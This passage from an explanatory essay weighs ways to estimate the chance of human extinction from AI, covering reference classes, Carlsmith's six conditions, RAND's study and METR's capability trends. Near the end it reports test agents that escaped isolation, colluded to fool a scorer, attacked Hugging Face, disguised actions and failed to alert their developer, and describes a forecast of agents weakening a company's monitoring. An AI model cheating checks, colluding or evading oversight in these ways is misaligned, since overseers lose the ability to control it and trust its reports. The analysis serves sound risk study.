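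The last survivors would also be the hardest to kill. Under the extended rule, a disaster that kills at least half of humanity has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and one that kills at least 99% has a 99% chance. But the remaining 1% would be some 80 million people, many of them in places the disaster had barely reached. Most disasters also weaken as they spread. A disease that kills many of its hosts has fewer left to infect, and a famine eases once fewer people need the remaining food. Steinhardt mentions a disputed theory that a supervolcano once cut the human population by 97%. If it is true, enough people still survived to rebuild.

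These considerations suggest that 1 in 5,000 is much too high for wars, famines and epidemics of the kinds in the record. They are less reassuring about a new kind of cause, particularly one that could seek out survivors. Early human hunters could keep killing a species as it became rare because they had other food to live on. Similarly, an AI that wanted everyone dead might not weaken as fewer people remained. We cannot tell how likely such an AI is by extrapolating from past plagues and wars.

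### How much a calm period should reassure

Spagat's example lets us measure how weak the evidence from a calm period is. Suppose wars that kill at least ten million people came once a century on average before 1945, and someone starts out 50% confident that the rate has since dropped to once in 500 years. The chance of no such war in the 81 years to 2026 is 44% at the old rate and 85% at the new one. Those calm years should raise the person's confidence that the rate has dropped to only about 66%.

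A single war of that size next year would cut this confidence to about 28%. Eight decades of peace are weaker evidence than one huge war because peace is common at both rates, while a huge war is five times as likely at the old rate. This is a good reason not to treat a quiet record as proof of safety from war or pandemics.

With any technology, even elevators, the worst accident so far may not be the worst possible, so this possibility alone is not a reason to think that AI is dangerous. Cirillo and Taleb needed data on hundreds of conflicts to estimate the risk of extremely large wars, and there is no similar list of AI disasters.

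Based on history alone, Steinhardt estimates a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within 25 years, and he adds 10 percentage points for AI. He bases the addition on his judgment of what AI is like, for example that it can copy itself, adapt quickly and perhaps coordinate in much larger groups than people can. He also accepts that other new technologies have not caused catastrophes on this scale, and he counts this as a reason to lower the estimate for AI.

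## Choosing what to compare advanced AI with

Taking an outside view of AI means choosing a reference class, a set of similar cases from which to estimate the risk of extinction. The estimate will be much lower if AI is treated as another technology than if it is treated as a more intelligent species, as Hinton suggests.

The logician John Venn described this difficulty, now called the reference-class problem, in 1866. Suppose that nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. Both statistics can be true, and an Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both classes. His doctor could look for records of a narrower class, Englishmen with tuberculosis who lived in Madeira. Advanced AI has no such class, because nobody has yet built a machine that outperforms people at most cognitive work.

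*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), by the economist Zachary Freitas-Groff, seems to be the first attempt to list the candidate classes and calculate a figure from each. The list helps show how much the choice of class matters.

### Past technologies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for treating AI as one more technology in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and people and organizations slowly learn to use those products, with each stage limited in how fast it can go. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so society has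 many chances to intervene after a method is invented and before it causes harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability of extinction and describe their essay as an account of the median outcome. A reader could accept that account and still think there is a 5% chance of something far worse.

Freitas-Groff uses past technologies to estimate the chance of extinction, listing inventions that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would kill everyone. The calculation, a variant of Laplace's rule, adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary non-extinction to the record. After n feared inventions and no extinctions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is therefore 0.5/(n + 1).

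The same history gives different chances of extinction within 50 years of a new invention, depending on how the inventions are counted. Grouping the feared inventions into about nine broad categories gives a 5% chance. Counting them one by one gives about 81 inventions and a 0.6% chance, while a third method gives about seven and a 6.3% chance. Including every invention, feared or not, could easily raise the count to 1,000 and lower the chance to 0.05%.

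A short list is also weak evidence of safety. If each of nine categories had carried a 40% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have had a 1% chance (0.6⁹) of surviving them all.

Another problem with counting technologies as if they were random draws from an urn, Bostrom's image for invention, is that people invented the weaker tools first because those were easier. The early draws may therefore be a poor sample of what is left.

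#### How the argument has changed since 2025

The two men have since changed the emphasis of their claim. In September 2025 they wrote that their account would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, published in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by self-improving AI. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) described advanced AI as transformative and called for "dramatic institutional change", though they still expected human organizations to set the pace.

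The July condition is a real concession because, if it were met, past technologies would be the wrong class to compare AI with. It may soon be tested. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. A doubling of pace is still some way short of a discontinuity. Outsiders also can't easily check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

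Critics dispute different parts of the comparison. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the only real disagreement left is whether AI will come to do everything a human can do, whereas electricity was never going to take over running the power company. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply with almost the same title, objects that some of the original essay's predictions about how well AI would forecast events and persuade people have already failed or soon will. These failures weaken the essay's view of what AI can do, but do much less to weaken its view of how slowly organizations change.

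The escapes of summer 2026 happened during testing. That is a more direct problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect most of the safeguards to work at a later stage.

### Species and peoples displaced by more capable ones

Bostrom made the comparison with other species famous in his book *Superintelligence*, observing that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Freitas-Groff considers it the most informative comparison, mainly because the arguments for fearing AI are about intelligence in general. If intelligent newcomers tend to take resources and push others aside, we should see this in biology.

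About half of all species of very large animals died out as early humans spread, according to the count that Freitas-Groff uses. That would suggest a 50% risk from advanced AI, but the figure rests on a single newcomer, chosen for the comparison because it caused extinctions. Seven other living species of great ape also have large brains and use tools, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that they caused. Averaging over all eight species lowers the share to 6.25%, and averaging over some 450 species of primates lowers it to 0.11%.

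This averaging may overcorrect. A footnote in the inventory cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Perhaps only a very large advantage in intelligence matters. If so, lemurs and gibbons provide no evidence about advanced AI, and the class again has only one member.

Invasive mammals provide more cases, since they bring abilities that the local species have never faced. Each predatory mammal species introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eating mammals had no measurable effect.

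The timescale also has to be converted, because the large animals disappeared over tens of thousands of years. Freitas-Groff gives equal weight to two conversions, though few people would have much confidence in either. The first assumes that AI acts at the speed of a biological species, which makes the risk over a few decades close to zero. The second measures time by computation, so the whole effect occurs once AI has performed as many calculations as all human brains had by the time of the extinctions. On that assumption, 50 years is long enough.

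There is also a large difference that no conversion removes. Mammoths did not design humans, test them or decide how many to make.

Peoples displaced by better-armed ones seem a closer comparison, since the victims could reason, negotiate and fight back. Freitas-Groff considered including them but decided against it because much of what happened to them was absorption or assimilation rather than extinction. That choice is defensible for a study of extinction, but it leaves out some of the best evidence about other outcomes. By one common estimate, the population of the Americas fell by about 90% in the century or so after 1492, mostly from disease. Survivors lost most of their land and power, and their descendants number in the tens of millions today. These cases suggest that such encounters more typically lead to a global catastrophe or lasting disempowerment than to the death of everyone.

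### Earlier jumps in economic growth

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different comparison in 2000. He sees very long-run economic growth as a series of modes, each with its own steady growth rate. In his rounded figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Farming multiplied the growth rate by about 280, and the Industrial Revolution multiplied it by 60. If another jump of similar size is coming, the economy will double every three weeks to three months.

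In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fitted a single curve, instead of separate modes, to estimates of world output over 12,000 years. In his model a larger economy produces more ideas, which make it grow faster still. The fitted curve reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the long-run path is unstable and could end in collapse as well as explosion, not as a literal forecast. Growth since about 1970 has been slower than his model would have predicted.

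Both models are evidence that very rapid change has precedents, which weakens the claim that AI must spread as slowly as electricity did, but neither gives a probability of extinction. Humanity survived both of Hanson's jumps, but two cases are too few to be reassuring. Under the rule Freitas-Groff uses for inventions, two jumps without an extinction imply a one-in-six chance of extinction at the third, and nearly all of that estimate comes from the rule's imaginary cases. The early data are also weak, since estimates of ancient output rely largely on guesses about population.

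### What the whole inventory gives

Freitas-Groff's results for the risk of extinction within 50 years are as follows:

| Reference class | Lowest and highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Extrapolation from AI accidents so far | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
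| Feared inventions | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Newly arrived, more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

Not all of these classes deserve equal attention. Very few AI accidents had killed anyone when Freitas-Groff did the work, and none of the curves fitted to them passed a statistical test. The 58.5% for products is the share of car models recalled within 50 years, and a defect such as a faulty seat belt is far less serious than human extinction. The class of other alleged threats is better documented, but Freitas-Groff expects it to give too low a figure for AI because threats such as asteroids would not seek out survivors, as an advanced AI might.

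Freitas-Groff concludes that the reference classes support a chance of extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI will control range from 5% to 60%. They are based partly on the shares that governments and companies control today, on the theory that a large organization is already a kind of superhuman intelligence. Such control need not be a catastrophe, since people willingly hand resources to governments and companies.

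Freitas-Groff argues that the list shows which class a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low number. This is a reply to people who dismiss the exercise as "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to its favorite class. Only the species and the car recalls on the list go above 10%, so anyone who claims that history supports a higher figure is relying almost entirely on what humans did to other animals.

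### Two trends that point in different directions

People can also extrapolate a trend instead of counting cases, but they still have to choose which trend. Those who argue from progress extend the trend in human welfare, while many people who fear AI extend the trend in what AI can do, usually as measured by METR.

METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time of this horizon at about 196 days. In November, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

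| | Child mortality | AI time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Latest value | 3.7% of newborns die before age five (2024) | Up to 27 hours for public models (November 2026) |
| Latest pace | Falls 1.5% a year, halving in about 46 years | Doubles in about 3.6 months |
| If that pace continues | 3.2% in 2034 | About 2,700 hours, more than a working year, in November 2028 |

The capability trend has surprised even people who study it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too low. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. METR has since added harder tasks.

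Several analysts have tested how reliable the chart is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace that is only about four months of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that equal steps on the chart are not equally hard. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The early part of the trend may therefore exaggerate how fast AI was improving.

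A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside AI companies, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. At the current pace, a constant gap of 33 times would put real work only a year and a half behind the chart, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful.

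Welfare figures do not measure how safe people are from future risks, and even a perfect measure of AI capability would not show how dangerous AI is. Capability and welfare could both keep rising for years without either trend contradicting the other.

### Which trend is fundamental

Hanson argues that forecasts should rest on patterns that have held across many earlier innovations, a position he has taken since a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction by AI. Usually, improvements arrive in small steps, competitors copy them, and no inventor outgrows the rest of the economy. People have feared hundreds of technologies, and most of the fears were exaggerated. If AI follows the same pattern, no single project will suddenly overpower everyone else, and fears about AI will prove exaggerated too.

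This argument is strong because it relies on many cases instead of a new theory. Its opponents reply that a trend can be extended only after someone has decided which trend is basic and which ones result from it. If capability is basic, people were safe in the past because machines were weak, and that safety could end when machines become stronger. If the gradual, competitive character of innovation is basic, rising capability will spread among many owners who keep one another in check. Anyone who has worked out which of these is right already has a model of how AI affects the world, and their forecast depends mostly on that model rather than on the past cases.

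Hanson's own research illustrates the reply. The record of single inventions suggests small steps, while his growth modes suggest that the next large change could speed up the economy 60-fold or more. Both are outside views from the same economist, but they lead to very different expectations for the century.

The record of past technologies still has some value. It shows that most new technologies spread slowly, so anyone who expects AI to be different should be able to explain why. But that explanation has to come from facts about AI, such as whether it can do its own research, rather than from the record.

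### Combining the classes

A person who can't decide on one class can give each a weight and combine them. Suppose that past technologies imply a 0.01% chance of extinction, earlier jumps in growth imply 1%, and displaced species imply 20%. These figures are invented, and so are the weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. The ordinary weighted average is

0.6 × 0.01% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.3%

The weighted geometric mean multiplies the figures together instead, after raising each to the power of its weight:

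0.01%^0.6 × 1%^0.3 × 20%^0.1 = 0.085%

The two answers differ by a factor of 27, even though the classes and weights are the same. The gap is wider in Freitas-Groff's real figures. The average over all the classes is 3.75% for the first 50 years, but the geometric mean is 0.032%, more than 100 times lower.

The ordinary average is the right one if only one of the classes is correct and each class's weight is the probability that it is the correct one. Someone who eats a wild mushroom and thinks there is a 10% chance that it belongs to a species that kills one eater in five has at least a 2% chance of dying, however harmless the other possible species are. The geometric mean would underestimate this risk because the mushroom is probably safe.

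The geometric mean suits cases where several people estimate the same quantity and their errors tend to be multiples, such as ten times too high or too low. Freitas-Groff borrowed it from research on pooling forecasts. If the figure for any reference class is zero, the geometric mean is also zero, so Freitas-Groff had to replace the zeros with the next-lowest figure. The ordinary average is better when the classes reflect different views of what AI is.

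However, the class that the person trusts least can have a large effect on the ordinary average. In the example, displaced species have a weight of only 10% but contribute 87% of the answer. Moving 5 percentage points of that weight to past technologies lowers the answer from 2.3% to 1.3%, and moving all 10 lowers it to 0.3%. By contrast, replacing the 0.01% for past technologies with zero barely changes the answer.

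The influence is legitimate if the 10% is a real credence, but often it isn't, because people give a small weight to a class they don't believe in out of politeness or caution, and 10% feels small. The person can check this by asking whether they would accept nine-to-one odds that the class is wrong, or whether 1% is closer to what they think. At 1%, with the rest of the weight on past technologies, the answer would be 0.5%.

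New evidence about AI should change the weights. If the person moved ten percentage points of weight from past technologies to displaced species because of METR's results, the combined estimate would rise from 2.3% to 4.3%, even without new evidence about either group.

### Signs that someone chose a class to fit the answer

A few warning signs apply equally to people who want a high number and people who want a low one:

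- The boundary of the class moved after the result was known. Listing feared inventions by category or one by one changes the risk by a factor of eight, so the method of counting should be settled first.
- The cases are on the list because of how they ended. Humans are a striking example of a capable newcomer partly because they wiped out so many other species.
- There are only one or two cases, so that the number comes almost entirely from the starting assumption.
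- The person uses another class when the subject changes. Someone who expects AI to compress a century of medical progress into a decade can't also dismiss the dangers on the ground that technologies always spread slowly.
- The outcome changes along the way, for example when a figure for how much land humans took from animals becomes a figure for extinction.
- No discovery about AI would make the person give the class up. Narayanan's "unless and until" passes this test, and people who compare AI to a new species should be able to name a discovery that would change their minds too.

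## Building an estimate from causes

Engineers often have to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study did this for catastrophic failures at nuclear power plants by splitting each failure into smaller events, giving each a probability and combining the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees, which work backward from an accident to its causes, and event trees, which work forward from the first thing to go wrong.

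Suppose a hospital has never lost all its power and wants to estimate the chance of that happening in a given year. The grid has a 10% chance of failing in any year. The backup generator fails to start in 5% of tests but in 30% of real outages, because the storms that bring down power lines also flood the basement where it stands. The chance of losing both is therefore 10% times 30%, or 3%, whereas using the test figure would give 0.5%. The calculation uses conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each event if the earlier ones have happened. A fire in the main switchboard could also cut the power, with a chance of 1% a year, which raises the total to about 4%.

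### Carlsmith's six conditions

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of this kind for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated how likely AI systems were to permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered only systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. The table calls these systems strategic agents.

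| Condition, to hold by 2070 | Probability if the earlier conditions hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic agents become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways nobody intended and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
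| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build an agent that would never seek power. He gave the third condition only 40% because an agent needs to behave well only in the situations it meets, and because testing, regulation and liability would discourage people from using one that might misbehave. He also saw a large gap between a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas) and the loss of all human power, but he thought a world that had allowed that much damage would be in serious trouble.

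The 5.1% is the probability of existential catastrophe. Extinction would also require the AI systems in control to kill everyone, and Carlsmith gives no probability for that. If it were 50%, the chance of extinction by this route would be 2.6%.

The two conditions at 40% leave a lot of room for disagreement. The next table changes only those two:

| Chance that safe agents are much harder to build | 20% chance that the damage grows into disempowerment | 40% chance | 80% chance |
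|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| 40% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| 80% | 5.1% | 10.3% | 20.6% |

Someone who thinks safety is fairly easy but that any large failure would spiral out of control gets 5.1%, and so does someone who thinks safety is hard but that a large failure could be contained. They agree on the overall risk but would spend money on different precautions, the first on preventing failures from spreading and the second on building safer agents. This is a good reason to publish the separate probabilities as well as their product.

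When Carlsmith used low and high probabilities for all six conditions, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which conditions he had come to think were more likely.

### Two ways to get the total wrong

People are usually reluctant to give any step in an argument a probability close to 100%, so a longer list of steps tends to produce a lower estimate. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and twenty give 1.2%, even if the twenty are the same ten events described in more detail. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

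The error is worse when the steps share a cause. Suppose making AI safe is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a catastrophe requires five safeguards to fail. If safety is hard, each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Beforehand, each failure looks 50% likely, and multiplying the five probabilities gives 3%. The true chance is about 30%, half of 0.9⁵, because the failures tend to happen together. After the first safeguard failed, a careful observer would raise the chance that the second fails from 50% to 82%, but this adjustment is difficult to make when the first failure is only imagined.

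Carlsmith knew of both problems and tried a version with three conditions, whose probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to about 4.6%. He admits that this is weak protection against them, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also notes that a short list can hide steps that all have to happen.

The opposite error is to estimate the risk from one route to disaster and treat it as the total risk. Carlsmith's product is a lower bound even for the danger he had in mind, because AI might seize power without meeting all six conditions, and he would add a percentage point or two to account for that. He also left out people who use AI to do harm. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people mistake one route for the total when they dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible, since AI could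 also make dangerous technologies easier for people to build.

If loss of control has a 5% chance of causing extinction and four other routes have a 3% chance each, the total is about 16%, provided the routes are independent. They probably aren't, because all of them become more likely if AI becomes very capable, and extinction can happen only once.

Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman sort the ways AI could kill everyone into five classes, based on who, if anyone, intends to kill. Every possible case fits somewhere, and a case that fits two classes goes into the earlier one. This helps avoid gaps and double counting if someone gives each class a probability and adds the five together. Critch and Tsimerman don't do this themselves. They wrote their paper to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and they offer one story for each class.

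In their story about states, governments program military drones to retaliate whenever a rival crosses certain lines, and one automatic response triggers the next until the war is global. Their story about institutions begins with robotics companies that no longer need the outside economy and come into armed conflict with their own governments. Carlsmith's six conditions cover neither case. Each story contains a dozen or more developments that may never happen, and some are set early, such as humanoid robots becoming commonplace from 2027. A story can show that a class contains a possible scenario, but it gives little evidence of how probable the class is.

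### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, tested the last stage of these stories. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. The team's leader writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer 2025) that they set aside whether AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could.

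The team examined three routes and reached a different answer on each:

- Nuclear war: they found no plausible way for it to kill everyone, even if AI launched every warhead in the world.
- Engineered disease: they could not tell whether it was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.
- Deliberate heating of the planet: they judged this a true extinction threat, though they were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

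The main obstacle to extinction is the difficulty of killing the last survivors. An event that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer notes that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI would therefore have to keep hunting for isolated groups after society had collapsed. The team concluded that the AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running without human help. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that extinction by these routes would not be plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

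Three skeptics looked for proof that extinction was out of reach and found two routes that they could not dismiss, so this result is less reassuring than it is sometimes taken to be. They did not estimate how likely either route is. The study is better evidence against confident claims that any AI disaster would kill everyone, since it explains in detail why killing nearly everyone is very different from killing everyone. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival in remote places would all fail, and that evidence that AI could start a disaster doesn't explain this.

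The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, objects in a rebuttal titled *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence would not be limited to RAND's three routes, and that conquerors seldom kill everyone they conquer. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that took control by forcing a similar surrender could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

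This is a strong reply to RAND's point about isolated survivors, because an AI that governed the world would not have to reach them in the middle of a collapse. But RAND's other requirements still apply. The AI would need a reason to kill the people it ruled, and machines that could keep running without them. The reply also makes the estimate depend more on loss of control, which Carlsmith's conditions cover and RAND's study did not.

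RAND's finding that extinction would have to be deliberate also conflicts with Critch and Tsimerman's class of unintended deaths, in which machines take over farmland and people starve. Both could be right, since RAND studied three routes, and a slow loss of food and income was not among them. But this starvation might stop short of extinction, because Critch and Tsimerman count the death of "almost all" humans, and people who grow their own food in places of no use to machines might survive.

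### The case for near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so the systems end up with goals that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence would pursue those goals using resources that people need to live. They don't claim to know how it would kill everyone, but they think the outcome is predictable, just as a beginner playing a top chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

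The chess comparison is persuasive about a contest that has already begun on equal terms, but humans start with the power stations and the chip factories, and they can decide whether to build a superintelligence at all. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that humans have this choice, which is why they want governments to stop anyone from building one.

Yudkowsky and Soares's level of confidence is hard to reach with a list like Carlsmith's. If strategic agents exist and each of the other five conditions has a 90% chance, the chance of disaster is only 59%. Reaching 95% takes 99% on each. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the list is backward, because disaster is the default and survival requires many things to go right. If safety needed five separate successes, each with a 50% chance, people would survive only 3% of the time. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which outcome depends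 on many conditions being met. Carlsmith's list assumes that safety is the default, which is reasonable for an agent that people can test, correct and switch off, but much less so for one that can stop them.

Timothy Gowers's account is useful because he started as a skeptic and has described how his thinking changed. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. His main argument then was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill people, and he doubted that it did. By October 2026 Gowers classed his old objections as "layer-1" arguments, the ones that come to mind first and already have well-known replies. The usual reply to his argument about wants is that a chess program needs no feelings to take a queen. Similarly, a system that plans toward a goal may try to gain resources or avoid shutdown because doing so helps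 it reach the goal, whether or not it has anything like a desire.

Gowers had avoided reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book, partly because he feared what he might feel obliged to do if they convinced him. When he did read it, he finished within a day and found it better than he had expected. He has joined the advisory panel of an institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Tsimerman set up the institute after winning a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, and leaving mathematical research. Gowers says he is still far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk. His change of mind is a reason to discard one common objection, but it doesn't give us a probability for any of Carlsmith's conditions.

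### What the Hugging Face attack changed

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. It meant to isolate them from one another and from real targets, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two employees of METR, an AI safety group, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another such group, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

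Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would check their methods. OpenAI had never switched that check on. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about ways to fool the scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked. Some gave up the chance of passing their own tasks so that others could learn from the attempt. In about 7% of the records that the investigators examined, an agent had disguised some of its actions.

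The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task and carried on. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), a handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did. One agent refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using its stolen access.

This evidence is much more relevant to some of Carlsmith's conditions than to others. It strongly supports the first two. Agents that divide up work, plan over several days and reason about how others will judge them have much of what he meant by planning and strategic awareness, and companies are clearly willing to build them. METR's measurements of what AI can do also support these two conditions.

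The attack is also evidence, though weaker, that safe agents are harder to build than unsafe ones. OpenAI did not want this behavior, and its training failed to prevent it. But the agents were taking a hacking test, and the main model involved was an internal one. Carlsmith's condition is about systems that people use despite such flaws, and a company that finds a flaw in testing can still fix it.

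The probabilities of the last three conditions have changed least. The attack caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access within days. Carlsmith expected warnings of this kind and thought they would reduce the risk if people responded well, so the attack's effect on these probabilities depends partly on what AI companies and governments do next.

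As a rough calculation, suppose someone who shared Carlsmith's original figures now gives each of the first two conditions 95%. They also think an incident like this is twice as likely if safe agents are much harder to build, which raises the probability of that condition from 40% to 57%. With the other three unchanged, the total rises from 5.1% to 12.7%. Certainty about the first two conditions, with the rest at their original figures, would have raised it to 9.9%, so anyone whose estimate is now far above 10% must also expect large failures to happen and to spread.

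Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, expects something like this. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra judged that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", starting from the cheating known six months earlier. Cotra thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled its research, and governments might by then depend on its systems. The six-month forecast covers only the ability to start such an operation, not a takeover.

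Cotra's judgment of the distance is informed, since few outsiders have seen more of the evidence, but nobody can measure what counts as halfway. The incident tested how agents cooperate and cheat, but not whether they could stay hidden from people who were looking for them. METR found that they were trying to fool the scorer rather than humans. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

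The agents showed some ability to deceive, one of RAND's four requirements. They showed no sign of wanting anyone dead, did not control physical infrastructure, and could not have survived without the people who ran their computers. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, had concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. For that to happen, according to Scribner's summary, AI would have to become much better at planning alone over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents made some progress on the first four but gave little evidence that they could resist a determined attempt to turn them off.

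### What AI risk models still lack

The attack also illustrates why reactor engineers' methods are hard to apply to AI. Those methods depend on listing in advance the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues consider this a poor fit for general-purpose AI, which works in open-ended settings, makes decisions in ways that people can't easily inspect, and can fail in ways that hide the failure. An engineer who drew a fault tree for OpenAI's test in June 2026 would probably have treated the agents as separate, because OpenAI had designed the test that way. The tree would then have left out the most important event, hundreds of agents failing together.

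The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced systems to model the risks with "state of the art" methods. It doesn't define those methods, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. After a workshop with 22 experts, they sorted the unsolved problems into five areas: how to structure a model, how much it should cover, how to combine data with expert judgment, how to check and update the results, and who should build and oversee it.

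One proposal is to use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events with arrows showing which ones affect the chances of others. A network can represent the shared causes that simple multiplication misses, and new evidence about one event changes the estimates for the events connected to it. But large networks are hard to compute, and they need many more probabilities than Carlsmith's six. Reactor engineers could base many of their probabilities on how often pumps and valves had failed. Nobody has such counts for most of the events that would lead to extinction by AI, so experts have to estimate the probabilities, which they find difficult to do reliably.

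## Using the numbers of experts and forecasters

Someone who can't count how often the steps toward extinction occur can still ask people who might judge their likelihood well. Experts know how AI works or have studied how it could go wrong. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accuracy, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within two years. Researchers have questioned both groups several times since 2022. The median answers range from 0.12% to 25%, partly because the questions covered different outcomes and dates.

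### The tournament of 2022

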